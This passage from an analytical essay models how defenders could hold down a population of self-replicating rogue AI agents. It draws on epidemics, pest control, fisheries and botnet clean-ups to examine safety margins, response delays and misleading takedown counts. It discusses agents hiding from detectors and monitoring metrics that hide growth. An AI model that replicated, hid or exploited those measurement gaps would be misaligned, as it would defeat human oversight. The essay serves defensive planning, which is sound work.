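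Crawley and Tanaka's model has a ceiling of this kind. An attempt can't succeed more than 100% of the time, so the population can't add more than κ agents per existing agent in each attempt. If losses are at least κ, no improvement in capability makes the population grow. In their main example losses are a fifth of κ, so defenders would need to raise them fivefold to prevent growth even if every attempt succeeded.

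Scarce hardware can have an even stronger effect. If only 100 suitable machines come within the agents' reach each month and the agents take them all, the population gains 100 agents a month whatever its size. With removal at 40% a month, it settles at 250. Better models make no difference unless they bring more machines within reach. Unlike the carrying capacity, this limit can slow growth while there are still few agents.

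A ceiling on growth lets a fixed effort hold the population down only while that effort stays effective. If agents get better at hiding and effectiveness falls by 10% a year, a margin of 1.25 lasts little more than two years. There is still a good argument for looking for ceilings, or creating them, before planning for endless growth in effort. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), which models an arms race between AI-assisted attackers and defenders, finds that structural defences become more valuable the faster the attacker improves. A limit on how quickly anyone can rent large amounts of computing power might be such a defence.

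### Steady, linear and stepwise increases

Suppose the growth rate rises in a straight line, rather than by a constant percentage, from 0.1 to 0.4 a month over the same 24 months, while removal stays at 0.4. The population falls to about 270 at month 24, then returns to its original size at month 48. With a linear rise, the population always takes as long to recover as the growth rate took to reach the removal rate.

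In the long run a linear rise is much easier to match. The growth rate goes up by 150% in the first year but only by 21% in the fifth, so a removal rate that rises by any constant percentage must eventually overtake it, though possibly too late. If removal rises by 12% a year, suppression fails after a little over three years, and the removal rate doesn't exceed the growth rate again until eleven years after that.

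Defenders who add a fixed amount of removal each year will eventually fall behind a growth rate that doubles every year. If they add as much each year as the whole programme started with, a margin of 4 lasts 53 months, by which time the programme is more than five times its original size.

AI models arrive in releases, so the growth rate may well rise in steps. Before each release, the margin has to be larger than the factor by which the release multiplies the growth rate. A margin of 4 is enough if a release triples the growth rate, but not if it quintuples it. Tracking the population would not reveal the problem beforehand, because the population shrinks at a steady rate until the release.

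If the growth rate doubles every year but budgets let defenders raise effort only once a year, each increase has to cover the need at the end of the year, so for most of the year they supply more effort than they need. On average, this takes 39% more effort than raising it continuously. With quarterly increases, the excess is about 9%. These figures assume that defenders know in advance how fast the growth rate will rise and that each increase comes on time.

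### Responding late

Defenders could instead wait for the population to rise and then respond. In the example with constant removal, just stopping the growth takes 41% more removal at month 30, twice the original amount at month 36, and two and a half times the original at month 40. Going back to the level of removal used before the outbreak isn't enough. Dibble and colleagues note the same problem with vaccination. If coverage has been slipping for years, restoring it to the level just before an outbreak may leave the disease able to spread, because the disease passed the threshold much earlier.

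Under fixed effort, acting late does not always take more total effort, because the logarithm of the population depends on the sum of all removal so far and not on its timing. Suppose defenders can double removal, from 0.4 to 0.8 a month, for six months. There are about 685 agents at month 40 whether they do this from month 24 to month 30 or from month 34 to month 40. But between months 24 and 40 the agents run for a total of about 1,700 agent-months with the early response and 5,200 with the late one, so the late response allows about three times as much opportunity for harm. The early response also reduces the population to about 18 agents, few enough that it might die out by chance.

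A late response compares much worse if staff time limits the number of takedowns. Holding the population steady takes 49 takedowns a month at month 24 and about 7,600 a month at month 40.

The one case for holding effort back is when defenders can't suppress the population all year but know that its growth will slow for a while. They can then concentrate their effort just before or after the slow period. In one of Carmona and Gandon's seasonal examples, spreading control evenly over the high season leaves an average 23% chance that a newly introduced infection takes hold. Using the same total effort in a short, intense burst that extends the low season reduces this to 17%. Defenders might have a similar opportunity if a software fix has a known release date, but not if the growth rate only ever rises.

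Effort usually can't jump as soon as someone notices a problem. Córdova-Lepe and colleagues model fishing effort as adjusting gradually because political, economic and technical obstacles prevent it from changing overnight. A response that lags too far behind can even make the system less stable. *The tipping effect of delayed interventions on the evolution of COVID-19 incidence* (2021) models restrictions that tighten or loosen according to past case numbers. Successive waves of infection shrink when the delay is short, but grow when it exceeds about eight days.

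The eight days come from how long people stay infectious, so a faster epidemic would leave less time. Defenders would also have less and less time to respond to a population whose growth keeps speeding up. If approving a new budget takes three months, the population grows by 12% during a delay starting at month 24, but becomes eight times as large during one starting at month 40. Defenders who set their budget by the current number of agents would therefore fall further behind each year, even if they never took longer to decide. They would do better to set it by a forecast of the growth rate when the new staff and computing power will be in place.

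## Checking the models against real suppression programmes

Real suppression programmes have had setbacks that each test a different part of the models. A faster strain of virus spread under unchanged restrictions, a pandemic kept pest-control crews at home, a cull made a population larger, and a barrier that had held for years failed.

### Alpha: faster growth under the same restrictions

England began its second national COVID-19 lockdown on 5 November 2020. Pubs and restaurants closed, and people needed a reasonable excuse to leave home, but schools stayed open. The government was responding to a surge of older strains, but a faster-spreading variant, later named Alpha, was already circulating in the south-east.

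Alpha and the older strains then spread through the same population under the same rules, so comparing them was close to running an experiment. Researchers could tell them apart with a common test because a mutation in Alpha makes the test miss one of the genes it looks for. From mid-November, more than 97% of the positive results with that gene missing were Alpha.

*Assessing transmissibility of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England* (Volz, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) used these results to compare weekly cases in 42 areas over four weeks. The table counts the 168 combinations of area and week.

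| | Alpha grew | Alpha did not grow |
|---|---|---|
| Other strains grew | 34 | 1 |
| Other strains did not grow | 97 | 36 |

The estimated average reproduction number during the lockdown was 0.92 for the older strains and 1.45 for Alpha. Both estimates are uncertain, and the range for Alpha runs from 0.91 to 1.89. The table is stronger evidence because it also rules out another explanation. If Alpha had differed only in having a shorter generation time, it would have grown faster than the other strains where they were growing and shrunk faster where they were shrinking. Instances where only Alpha grew would then have been about as common as instances where only the others grew, but there were 97 of the first kind and 1 of the second.

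Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021), in *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, used phone mobility data and surveys of social contacts to compare regions with a lot of Alpha and regions with little, and found no substantial difference. This counts against another possible explanation for Alpha's faster growth, that it happened to start in places where people mixed more. They estimated that its growth rate was 0.104 a day higher than that of the previously dominant strain. With 5.5 days between one infection and the next, that makes its reproduction number 77% higher. The lowest estimate from their other methods was 43%.

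A lockdown resembles fixed effort, since it prevents roughly the same share of infections however many people are infected. If it holds the reproduction number at 0.92, a 9% rise in transmissibility is enough to make the epidemic grow. Even the lowest estimate of the Alpha variant's increase in transmissibility is nearly five times that.

#### Why the national total hid the problem

Total cases fell during the lockdown, so it appeared to be working. Vöhringer, Sanderson and colleagues (2021), in *Genomic reconstruction of the SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*, later analysed 281,178 virus genomes from 315 local areas. In 78% of those areas, Alpha had grown during the lockdown while the other strains shrank.

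A falling total can hide a growing strain for weeks. If the reproduction number is 1.45 for Alpha and 0.92 for other strains, total infections keep falling until Alpha causes about 15% of them. If Alpha starts at 1% of infections and each generation takes 6.5 days, this takes about six weeks, which is longer than the lockdown lasted. By then, total infections are down by about 30%, while Alpha infections are up tenfold.

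This delay adds to the one in the previous section, where a single population had to grow back from a low level before anyone noticed. A faster-growing minority of rogue AI agents could go unnoticed in the same way, if a few ran on a newer model than the rest.

### Raising effort in England and Denmark

In December, England replaced the lockdown with regional restrictions. Alpha kept growing in most areas even as the government tightened the rules, and daily cases peaked at 72,088 on 29 December. The government announced a third lockdown on 4 January 2021, and this time it closed schools to most children.

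Vöhringer and colleagues found that the third lockdown was strict enough to shrink both Alpha and the other strains in 93% of areas. Alpha fell from about 50,000 new cases a day at its peak to about 2,750 by 1 April. The strain that had been most common in November fell to fewer than ten cases a day, and most of the other older strains probably disappeared. So restrictions that only just suppress the fastest-growing strain can eliminate slower ones, as the fixed-effort model predicts.

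It is less clear how much of this was due to the stricter rules. *Changes in symptomatology, reinfection, and transmissibility associated with the SARS-CoV-2 variant B.1.1.7* puts the reproduction number at about 0.8 in the three regions where Alpha caused at least 80% of infections. That is surprisingly low, because it falls within the range of 0.7 to 0.9 estimated for the first lockdown, before Alpha existed. People may have followed the rules more closely in January, or Alpha's transmission advantage may have been smaller under lockdown. Growing immunity from infection and vaccination also helped.

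England tightened its regional restrictions in December, but imposed the lockdown that suppressed Alpha only after the variant was causing most cases. Denmark acted earlier. According to *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark*, the country's first identified case dated from 14 November 2020, and genome sequences shared by Danish scientists prompted a European Union warning about Alpha a month later. Early Danish estimates put Alpha at 36% to 55% more transmissible than other strains.

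The Danish government tightened its restrictions in early January, while Alpha still caused only a small share of cases. Alpha replaced the other strains over the next few months, but total cases stayed far below their December peak. This is the clearest case in this section of defenders raising effort before a faster type had taken over. They could act early because they were counting the strains separately.

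### Delta: faster growth and weaker control

The Delta variant, first detected in India, appeared in English samples in March 2021. Once again one strain grew while another shrank, with Delta outgrowing Alpha by about 59% every 5.1 days. By 26 June, Delta made up 98% of the genomes that Vöhringer and colleagues sampled.

Delta is a messier test than Alpha because England was lifting restrictions as it spread, so some of the rise in infections would have happened without the variant. *Trends in SARS-CoV-2 infection prevalence during England's roadmap out of lockdown* reports that the share of people infected fell from 1.54% in mid-January to 0.09% on 13 May, then rose to 0.76% by 12 July.

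Vaccines also protected less well against infection with Delta, and reinfections were more frequent. In the terms used for rogue AI, growth rose and effectiveness fell together, as would happen if better models let agents reproduce faster and made them harder to find.

Vöhringer and colleagues calculate that if higher transmissibility alone explained the spread of the new variants, the basic reproduction number would have risen from 2.5–3 in spring 2020 to 6–7 for Delta. By the coverage rule, the share of people who need full protection would then have risen from 60–67% to 83–86%. Vaccines protected imperfectly, so even vaccinating nearly everyone might only just have been enough. Cases rose in early July although more than 90% of adults had antibodies.

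Vöhringer and colleagues expected Delta to cause new waves in countries that had so far controlled the virus with few people vaccinated. New Zealand was one of these. It had eliminated earlier strains with a strict lockdown in 2020, and it went back into one within a day of finding a Delta case in August 2021. Cases fell but did not reach zero, and in October the government gave up on elimination. This fits the earlier result that elimination can take impractically long when removal is only slightly faster than growth. It doesn't show that the strictest lockdown would have failed to eliminate Delta, because the government had begun to ease the rules in Auckland before it gave up on elimination.

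### Malaria: what happens when control stops

Effort can also fall below the threshold while growth stays the same, and malaria programmes provide many examples. In *Malaria resurgence*, Cohen, Smith and colleagues (2012) searched the literature for past resurgences and sorted their suggested causes, including weakened control programmes. They explain that without control, malaria returns to a level that depends on ecology, how well the local mosquitoes transmit it, and social and economic conditions. The fixed-effort model predicts a similar return to the carrying capacity.

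*Resurgent and delayed malaria* describes a trial in Garki, northern Nigeria, where spraying houses with insecticide and giving people preventive drugs greatly reduced malaria despite very high transmission. After the trial ended, malaria soon returned to its previous level.

Uganda provides better evidence that the control measures themselves reduced malaria. Malaria resurged after a successful programme of spraying and bed nets ended, and fell again when spraying resumed. A change in the weather could explain one of these swings, but is less likely to explain both.

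In Sri Lanka, the end of the first eradication programme led to an epidemic. The logistic equation cannot reproduce this, because in that equation a recovering population rises smoothly to its carrying capacity and stops. An epidemic model can reproduce it if the model includes lower immunity among people who haven't been exposed to the disease for years.

Malaria may stay low instead of resurging if a programme has also made lasting progress against mosquitoes or greatly improved access to treatment, and if those improvements continue. These measures reduce growth as well as removing existing infections. A programme that only removes infections does not change the growth rate, so its gains last only while it is funded.

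### Sea lampreys: a lapse that crews reversed

The sea lamprey is a parasitic fish that feeds on other fish in the Great Lakes. Crews put a poison called lampricide into streams to kill the larvae before they mature and swim out to the lakes. According to the Great Lakes Fishery Commission (2025), control that began in the 1950s eventually reduced lampreys to about 10% of their historic highs.

Travel restrictions then kept many crews at home during the pandemic. Ontario Out of Doors, a fishing and hunting magazine, reported that they carried out only about 33% of normal treatments in 2020 and 75% in 2021. This was a rare chance to see how the population would respond to less control. *Sea Lamprey control reduction during the COVID-19 pandemic* analysed several decades of data on adult lampreys and the wounds they leave on other fish. The US Geological Survey says both increased substantially,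 in some circumstances more than tenfold.

Under the fixed-effort model, we would expect a strong response. If the historic highs were close to the carrying capacity, a population at 10% of that capacity implies a safety margin of 0.9. Permanently cutting effort to a third of its previous level would lower the margin to 0.3, and the population would rise towards 70% of carrying capacity, seven times its previous size. Even a permanent cut of a quarter would more than triple the population.

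The lapse lasted only about two years, so the total catch of adults rose much less than that.

| Year | Adult lampreys caught | Compared with 2017–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2019 average | 38,167 | |
| 2024 | 46,786 | 23% more |
| 2025 | 37,800 | 1% less |

The 2024 figure comes from SooToday, a news site in Ontario, and the 2025 figure from Outdoor News' *Report shows invasive sea lamprey abundance returning to pre-pandemic levels*. In 2024 there were still far more lampreys than before the pandemic, although crews were back to their normal level of work. The commission's chair expected high numbers for another year or two. Larvae that survive a missed treatment take time to grow up, so the adult count lags behind changes in effort.

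By 2025, the usual effort had brought the total number of lampreys back to its usual level. This is how a population behaves under fixed effort, and it suggests that the lampreys did not pass a break-out size during the lapse. Lake Superior may be an exception, because numbers there were still rising in 2025 while they fell in the other four lakes.

The crews may also have been doing more than was needed to hold the lampreys down. Ontario Out of Doors notes that they had increased treatments about a decade earlier because of lamprey numbers. Their task was also easier in one important respect than defending against rogue AI, because lampreys breed no faster after a pandemic than before it, so returning to the old effort restored the old safety margin.

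### Green crabs: removal that increased the population

In all the models so far, removing more individuals leaves a smaller population, but sometimes a higher death rate leads to a larger one. Ecologists call this the hydra effect. The term usually refers to the population's average size over a long period, though a cull can also cause a single sharp increase.

*Stage-specific overcompensation, the hydra effect* (Grosholz, Ashton and colleagues, 2021) describes a rebound of European green crabs in Seadrift Lagoon, a small and nearly closed lagoon in California. The crabs eat native shellfish and cost the US shellfish industry about $20 million a year. The researchers began trapping them in the lagoon in 2009, hoping to eradicate them. Trapping reduced the population from about 125,000 in 2009 to fewer than 10,000 in 2013, but by 2014 it had risen to about 300,000.

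Adult green crabs eat young ones. The traps caught mostly adults, because small crabs could escape through the mesh, so trapping removed the main predator of the next generation. In 81 tank trials, each with one larger crab and five juveniles, cannibalism was more likely when the size difference was larger. An adult about eight times as wide as a juvenile ate it 90% of the time. Crabs of similar size rarely ate each other, which explains why cannibalism within the huge new generation did not reduce its numbers.

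#### How a cull can backfire

The Canadian fisheries scientist William Ricker described this kind of relationship in 1954. Suppose each adult produces 20 young that could survive the year, but the more adults there are, the more young they eat. If P is the number of adults, the number of surviving young might be

20P × e^(−P/20,000).

The figures are invented, and the table assumes that no adults die between the cull and the next count.

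| Adults left after the cull | Share of adults removed | Surviving young | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80,000 | 0% | 29,000 | 109,000 |
| 20,000 | 75% | 147,000 | 167,000 |
| 5,000 | 94% | 78,000 | 83,000 |
| 1,000 | 99% | 19,000 | 20,000 |

Removing three-quarters of the adults makes the population about 50% larger. Trappers have to remove 98% of the adults to end up with fewer young than if they had done nothing.

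The logistic equation leaves this out. In it, a smaller population also grows faster per head, but never fast enough for removal to push the population above its carrying capacity. Anyone who planned the cull with the fixed-effort model would have expected crab numbers to fall steadily, and they did for the first few years.

#### How strong the evidence is

Grosholz and colleagues also trapped crabs in four nearby bays where nobody was trying to eradicate them. None of those bays had a similar increase in 2014, so good conditions along the whole coast are an unlikely explanation. Genetic tests showed that the lagoon's crabs were largely isolated from other populations, which makes an influx of larvae from elsewhere unlikely. Females might have produced more eggs because there was more food per crab. An unusually high share of females were carrying eggs in 2013, but the share was nearly as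 high in 2011 and no population explosion followed.

This is much better evidence than most culls provide, although it comes from one lagoon and one exceptional year. The young crabs of 2014 soon grew up and began eating the next generation. With continued trapping, the population stayed between 30,000 and 50,000 from 2015 to 2018, about a quarter to two-fifths of its original size. So the cull eventually suppressed the crabs, but it never came close to eradicating them.

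A later model, described in *An integrated integral projection model*, gives similar results for trapping. Light trapping barely changes the number of green crabs in the long run, while keeping 2,800 of the most effective traps in the water all year cuts it to 25% of what it would otherwise be and leaves only small crabs. UC Davis, the researchers' university, reports that the practical lesson Grosholz drew was to aim for "functional eradication", which means keeping a species rare enough to limit the damage it does.

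Rogue AI agents might produce a hydra effect if established agents kept rivals off the machines they controlled and defenders mostly removed the established ones. There is no evidence yet on whether agents would exclude rivals this way. If they did, a falling count of the agents that defenders know how to find would be misleading.

### Screwworm: a barrier that failed

The New World screwworm is a fly whose larvae eat the flesh of living animals. By 1966, the United States had eradicated it by releasing huge numbers of sterile males. A wild female that mates with a sterile male leaves no viable offspring. Gibbs (2026) recounts in *Flesh-eating screwworm cases surge across U.S. southwest* how the United States and its partners then pushed the fly south through Mexico and Central America. Continued releases in Panama kept it from coming back.

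The barrier failed in 2023, when Panama and Costa Rica found a renewed outbreak. By 2026 the fly was back in the United States. Vasquez (2026) reports in *Here's where things stand with New World screwworm in Texas* that the state had eight cases by 12 June and that millions of sterile flies were already being released. The next table gives the national totals for the autumn.

| Date in 2026 | Confirmed animal cases in the United States |
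|---|---|
| 29 October | about 75 |
| 6 November | 116 |
| 12 November | 128 |
| 4 December | 218 |

The first two figures are from Gibbs, and the third is from Kite's *USDA reports sharp spike in New World screwworm infestations* (2026). The last is from Texas Business Brief's *Screwworm Outbreak Reaches New Weekly High in Texas* (2026), which gives 163 cases in Texas, 46 in New Mexico and 9 in Arizona.

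The outbreak is clearly spreading, but we can't work out how fast the fly population is growing from the case counts. The latest weekly counts in Texas rose from 13 to 24 to 37, but the national totals imply a more erratic pace of about 36 new cases a week in early November, then 14, then 29. These are also counts of infested animals, not flies, and they rise when inspectors look harder.

#### Why sterile flies create a break-out size

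Suppose there are W wild males and S sterile males in an area, each sterile male is u times as successful at mating as a wild one, and each female mates once. The share of females that mate with a wild male is then

W/(W + uS).

If the wild population would multiply by R0 in each generation without control, it grows when R0 times this share is above 1, which means when

W > uS/(R0 − 1).

The break-out size is the population size above which a constant removal effort no longer holds the population down. With 10 million sterile males that are a tenth as successful at mating as wild ones, and an R0 of 5, it is 250,000 wild males. A population below that size shrinks faster as it gets smaller, because the ratio of sterile to wild males rises. If R0 rises to 6, the break-out size falls to 200,000.

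Releasing a constant number of sterile flies therefore works much like a fixed catch. It is very effective at keeping an area clear when few wild flies are present, as the barrier in Panama did, but much less effective once they are established.

The plant in Panama that supplied the barrier produced about 20 million sterile flies a week before the outbreak and about 100 million by 2025. If all of them were released at the original barrier, the break-out size there would be five times as large. But the barrier had covered a narrow strip of land, and the outbreak stretched across Central America and Mexico. That is far more than five times the area, so spreading the flies across it leaves fewer in each place than before.

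This agrees with *New World screwworm spreads across Southwest* (Davies, 2026), which reported that a shortage of sterile flies was hampering the response in late November. The shortage helps explain why the outbreak has been hard to stop, but not why the barrier failed when the fly was still in a small area.

People may have carried the fly past the barrier by moving infested cattle, which would count as reseeding. Or the sterile males may have become less successful at mating, which would lower u and therefore the break-out size. The case counts fit either explanation. The first would call for checks on cattle and the second for better sterile males, and neither remedy would do much about the other problem. For now, Texas is using both sterile flies and limits on moving animals in all or part of 50 counties.

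### Growth that keeps rising remains untested

These cases support the existence of a threshold. In England, under the same rules, the strain above the threshold spread while the one below it declined. In Uganda, malaria returned when control stopped and retreated when it resumed. The cases also show that the usual measures of success can improve while a programme is failing. Total cases fell as Alpha spread, and crab numbers fell for years before they rose sharply.

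The suppression programmes provide much less evidence about growth that speeds up year after year. The largest increase among them came from the COVID-19 variants, which multiplied the virus's average growth over 5.1 days by 2.39 in less than a year, according to estimates by Vöhringer and colleagues. Starting from a basic reproduction number of 2.75, this would raise the uncontrolled growth rate from about 20% to 37% a day. Even that is less than a doubling, whereas a growth rate that doubled every year would rise 32-fold in five years.

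England also kept up with the variants by adding new measures rather than by steadily increasing the existing ones. It closed schools, which it could do only once, and introduced vaccines, which took effect while restrictions were still in place. Defenders against a rogue AI population might also find new tools in time, but the history of these programmes gives no reason to count on a new one for every doubling.

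## Measuring growth and removal, and noticing failure early

Denmark could act early against the Alpha variant because its scientists were already tracking it separately. Defenders against a rogue AI population would need similar warning, so they would have to know their safety margin (the removal rate divided by the growth rate) before the population started to rise.

Counting the population twice gives only the difference between its growth and removal rates. A population that shrinks by 10% a month might have a growth rate of 40% and a removal rate of 50%, a margin of 1.25, or a growth rate of 5% and a removal rate of 15%, a margin of 3. In the first case, the growth rate would have to rise by only a quarter to stop the decline, while in the second it would have to triple. Defenders therefore need a separate estimate of at least one of the rates to know their margin.

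### Estimating the growth rate

Growth is easiest to measure before removal begins. If a count rises from 20 to 160 in eight weeks, the population has doubled three times, and its growth rate is ln(160/20)/8, or 26% a week. This works only while the population is small, because crowding later slows growth. Early counts also tend to exaggerate growth, because detection improves as people learn what to look for and because lineages that died out by chance go unnoticed and uncounted. For a suppression programme, overestimating growth is safer than underestimating it.

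Counting often starts too late. Conficker, a worm that hijacked Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, but the main record of infected machines begins in February 2009, when the worm was already near its peak in Pakistan and Ukraine. In *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015) therefore ignored their growth estimates for such countries.

Once control has begun, defenders can estimate both the growth rate and the removal rate from a change in effort. Suppose a population shrinks by 10% a month at full effort and grows by 15% a month while half the staff are away. Losing half of the removal changed the net rate by 25 percentage points, so full removal is 50% a month and growth is 40%. This assumes that removal is proportional to effort and that the growth rate stayed the same. Cutting effort on purpose would be reckless if the population might pass a break-out size,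 but defenders could learn from strikes and outages, as lamprey researchers did from the pandemic.

### Estimating the removal rate

Fisheries scientists tag fish, release them and record how many turn up in later catches. Defenders could do something similar with decoys, harmless programs that look like rogue agents to a detector but can't reproduce. If 122 of 200 decoys are still running after a month, the removal rate is −ln(122/200), or about 49% a month. With so few decoys, the true rate could easily be from 38% to 61%.

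The decoys also have to be as hard to find as real agents. Hoyle's (2024) working paper on tuna fisheries, *Effort creep in longline and purse seine CPUE*, lists similar difficulties with tagged tuna. Tagged fish may not mix fully with the rest of the stock, some die on release, and the share of recaptured tags that crews report varies.

Defenders can also estimate the removal rate from how long known agents survive. Suppose they follow 100 agents for 60 days. They catch 50 after an average of 10 days each, and the other 50 keep running. That makes 3,500 agent-days in total, so the removal rate is 50/3,500, or 1.4% a day. Using only the 50 caught agents would give 10% a day, about seven times the actual rate.

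Averages can hide large differences between individuals. *MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, studied Mozi, a network of hijacked routers, video recorders and similar devices. The mean infection lasted 48.8 hours, which implies a loss rate of 49% a day. If every infection had faced the same risk of ending, the median would have been about 34 hours, but it was only 10.4, because many infections ended within hours while a few lasted for months. Calculating the loss rate from the median would give about 160% a day.

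Mozi lost infected devices quickly but did not shrink. Somebody sent out an update in late 2023 to shut it down, yet in 2025 Mohammed and colleagues still found a fairly stable count of about 12,500 infected devices a day. At a loss rate of 49% a day, roughly 6,000 new infections a day must have been replacing them. Some probably came from newly connected devices with old flaws. At one internet provider in Pakistan, infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014.

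### The Conficker clean-up

Conficker infections lasted far longer than Mozi's. A group of companies and researchers took over the web domains from which the worm fetched its instructions. Infected machines kept contacting those domains, so researchers could count the machines. The attackers soon gave up, and the later decline therefore came mostly from people cleaning, upgrading and replacing machines unopposed.

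Asghari and colleagues fitted a curve to infections in each of 62 countries, with logistic growth up to a peak, typically in late 2010, and a constant percentage decline afterwards. In the median country, the number of infected machines fell by 0.9% a week, or 37% a year, which halves it in about a year and a half. The slowest declines were about 23% a year and the fastest over 50%. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

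The constant percentage decline fits the fixed-effort model, since a fixed number of clean-ups a week would have removed a growing share of the remaining machines. But 0.9% a week is only about 4% a month, and a clean-up ten times as fast would still not quite hold down agents with a growth rate of 40% a month. The true removal rate was probably somewhat higher than the decline suggests, because some machines caught the worm again after cleaning.

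Several countries had set up national centres that told internet providers which customers had infected machines and helped those customers clean them. Germany's centre reported its success by counting website visitors and clean-ups. However, Asghari and colleagues found no evidence that Conficker infections fell faster in countries with such centres than elsewhere. Providers may have ignored Conficker because it was already harmless, so the centres might do better against a live threat.

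Even counting the machines was difficult, because logs record internet addresses, which can change. A home connection in Germany typically gets a new address every day, while one in the Netherlands may keep the same address for months. A weekly count of addresses would have greatly exaggerated Germany's problem, so Asghari and colleagues used hourly counts. They also had to discard sudden drops from times when the logging servers were down. An overnight fall in the number of rogue agents could likewise be caused by failed detectors, so defenders should first check that theirs are still working.

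### Why takedown counts mislead

The number of removals is effectiveness times effort times population, or qEN. If takedowns double, any of the three could be the reason. The table assumes that the growth rate has not changed.

| What doubled | Takedowns | Takedowns per hour of work | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | Doubled | Same | Doubled |
| Effectiveness | Doubled | Doubled | Doubled |
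| Population | Doubled | Doubled | Same |

Dividing removals by hours worked corrects for effort, but a rise in that rate could still come from either better tools or more agents. Fisheries scientists have long had this problem with catch per unit of effort, which they use to estimate the size of a stock.

#### Catch rates that stay high

If q is constant, the catch per boat-day is proportional to the stock. Hoyle gives a more general formula,

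catch per unit of effort = αN^β.

Here α is a constant and β describes how closely the catch rate follows the stock. When β is below 1, the catch rate changes less than the stock does, which fisheries scientists call hyperstability. In *Is catch-per-unit-effort proportional to abundance?*, Harley, Myers and Dunn (2001) compared catch rates with research surveys and found that catch rates tend to stay high while stocks fall. If β were 0.5, a 90% fall in the stock would reduce the catch rate by only 68%.

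Misleading catch rates contributed to the collapse of the northern cod off Newfoundland. As the stock shrank, the remaining cod gathered in dense shoals, and trawlers kept finding them. Official assessments in the 1980s relied partly on the trawlers' catch rates and overestimated the stock, so the government allowed too much fishing.

For defenders, the same effect would hide growth instead of decline. With β at 0.5, takedowns per hour would only double if the population quadrupled. This could happen if investigators spent their time at a few providers where rogue agents were easy to find, while most new agents were elsewhere. It would also happen if investigators were already overloaded.

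#### Fishing power that rises every year

Even when β is 1, q can change over time. Palomares and Pauly (2019) reviewed more than 50 studies of fishing power. According to the University of British Columbia, they found that equipment such as satellite navigation and fish-finders increased fishing power by about 2% a year on average. At that rate, the fishing power of ten boats doubles in 35 years, but managers who only count boats see no change.

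Shorter studies tend to find faster increases. Hoyle quotes Palomares and Pauly's formula for the annual percentage increase,

13.8 × (years studied)^(−0.511),

which gives 4.3% for a ten-year study and 1.3% for a century. Researchers often choose short periods because an important new device has just arrived, so short studies may exaggerate the usual pace. But long studies often leave out upgrades to existing boats and what crews learn, so they probably understate it. In an Australian prawn fishery, boats with satellite navigation and a plotter caught 7% more than boats with neither in the first year, and 12% more by the third year, as crews got used to the equipment. Hoyle advises stock assessors to test several rates of increase, and considers zero rarely plausible.

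Takedown tools could improve much faster than boats. Hoyle cites research on US patents in which the fastest-improving technologies nearly always depended on software.

In a fishery, rising fishing power can hide a decline. If fishing power (q) rises by 3% a year and the catch rate stays constant for ten years, the stock has fallen by about a quarter. Defenders who overlooked a similar rise in q would think a shrinking population was steady, and might spend too much. A falling q is more dangerous for them. If agents get better at hiding, takedowns per hour can fall while the population grows, and defenders could mistake that fall for success.

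Fisheries scientists deal with this by sending out research vessels that fish the same way each time. Defenders could run one unchanged detector on a random sample of accounts and machines, separately from the search for agents to remove. The detector could miss some agents, as long as the share it found stayed constant.

A second, independent method can show how much the detector misses. Mohammed and colleagues used the Mozi botnet's own contact lists to find 172,706 hosts that had never attacked their small set of monitored addresses. When they checked a much larger set of addresses, all but 3.5% of those hosts appeared. This check gives false reassurance if both methods miss the same agents.

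### Warning signs near the threshold

A population can also show warning signs before Rc reaches 1. In the earlier reseeding example, lineages lasted longer and the population settled at a higher level as the growth rate approached the removal rate. Such a population also takes longer to return to its usual level after a surge, which scientists call critical slowing down.

A surge shrinks at the rate c − r, the removal rate minus the growth rate, so it halves in a time of ln(2)/(c − r). The table continues the example, with removal at 70% a month, natural losses at 10% a month and 20 arrivals a month. The third column shows the standard deviation of the population.

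| Growth rate (r) per month | Average population | Typical swing | Time for half of a surge to disappear |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | ±20 | 3.5 months |
| 60% | 200 | ±40 | 7 months |
| 65% | 400 | ±80 | 14 months |
| 68% | 1,000 | ±200 | 35 months |

The swings get larger but stay at 20% of the average, so a chart of percentage changes would not show the increase. Successive monthly counts also become more alike, because the population takes longer to recover from each disturbance.

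#### How well the signs work on real diseases

*Early warning signals of malaria resurgence in Kericho, Kenya* (Harris, Hay and Drake, 2020) tested these ideas on hospital records from two tea plantations. The drug chloroquine had kept malaria down there for decades. From the early 1980s the parasite gradually became resistant, so the same programme became less effective. An outbreak in April 1993 was far larger than any in the earlier records.

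Harris and colleagues calculated ten statistics over a moving 40-month window. Nine rose before the outbreak, as the theory predicts. To check whether the rises could be due to chance, they shuffled the monthly figures 10,000 times and repeated the calculation. Only five of the ten ever gave a clear signal by this test. The evidence for slower recovery strengthened sharply about two years before the outbreak, but the size of the swings gave no clear signal until four months before. The average number of cases rose steadily, but about one in six of the shuffled series rose as consistently.

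One indicator gave a signal more than five years before the outbreak, but the signal disappeared a few months later. A health service watching at the time could not have known whether it was an early warning or a false alarm. We can't estimate from a single outbreak how often such signals are wrong. Harris and colleagues also tested ten statistics at once and left how to correct for that to later work.

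In *Performance of early warning signals for disease re-emergence*, Proverbio, Kemp and colleagues (2022) studied second waves of COVID-19 in 2020. They found that the signals can work when the reproduction number rises slowly and random fluctuations are not too extreme, but that faster changes or irregular noise can obscure them. The signals can also appear without any threshold. In *Critical-like growth in non-critical transitions*, Looker, Rock and Dyson (2026) show that swings and recovery times can grow in some systems whose long-run stability has not changed. They suggest using this growth to predict waves of infection, but it would be a false alarm for defenders trying to tell whether Rc is about to pass 1.

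Most of the support still comes from theory and simulation. In *Anticipating the emergence of infectious diseases* (2017), Brett, Drake and Rohani found that their methods worked well on simulated data. But in *Anticipating infectious disease re-emergence and elimination* (2022), Tredennick, O'Dea and colleagues still described studies of real disease data as scarce.

These signs would probably be least useful against agents whose growth rate rises quickly. If the rate doubles every year, it rises from 65% to 68% a month in less than a month, while a surge takes more than a year to shrink by half, so the population has no time to settle into the pattern in the table. Harris and colleagues also don't expect the method to detect a resurgence that follows a sudden change, and the release of a much better model would be such a change.

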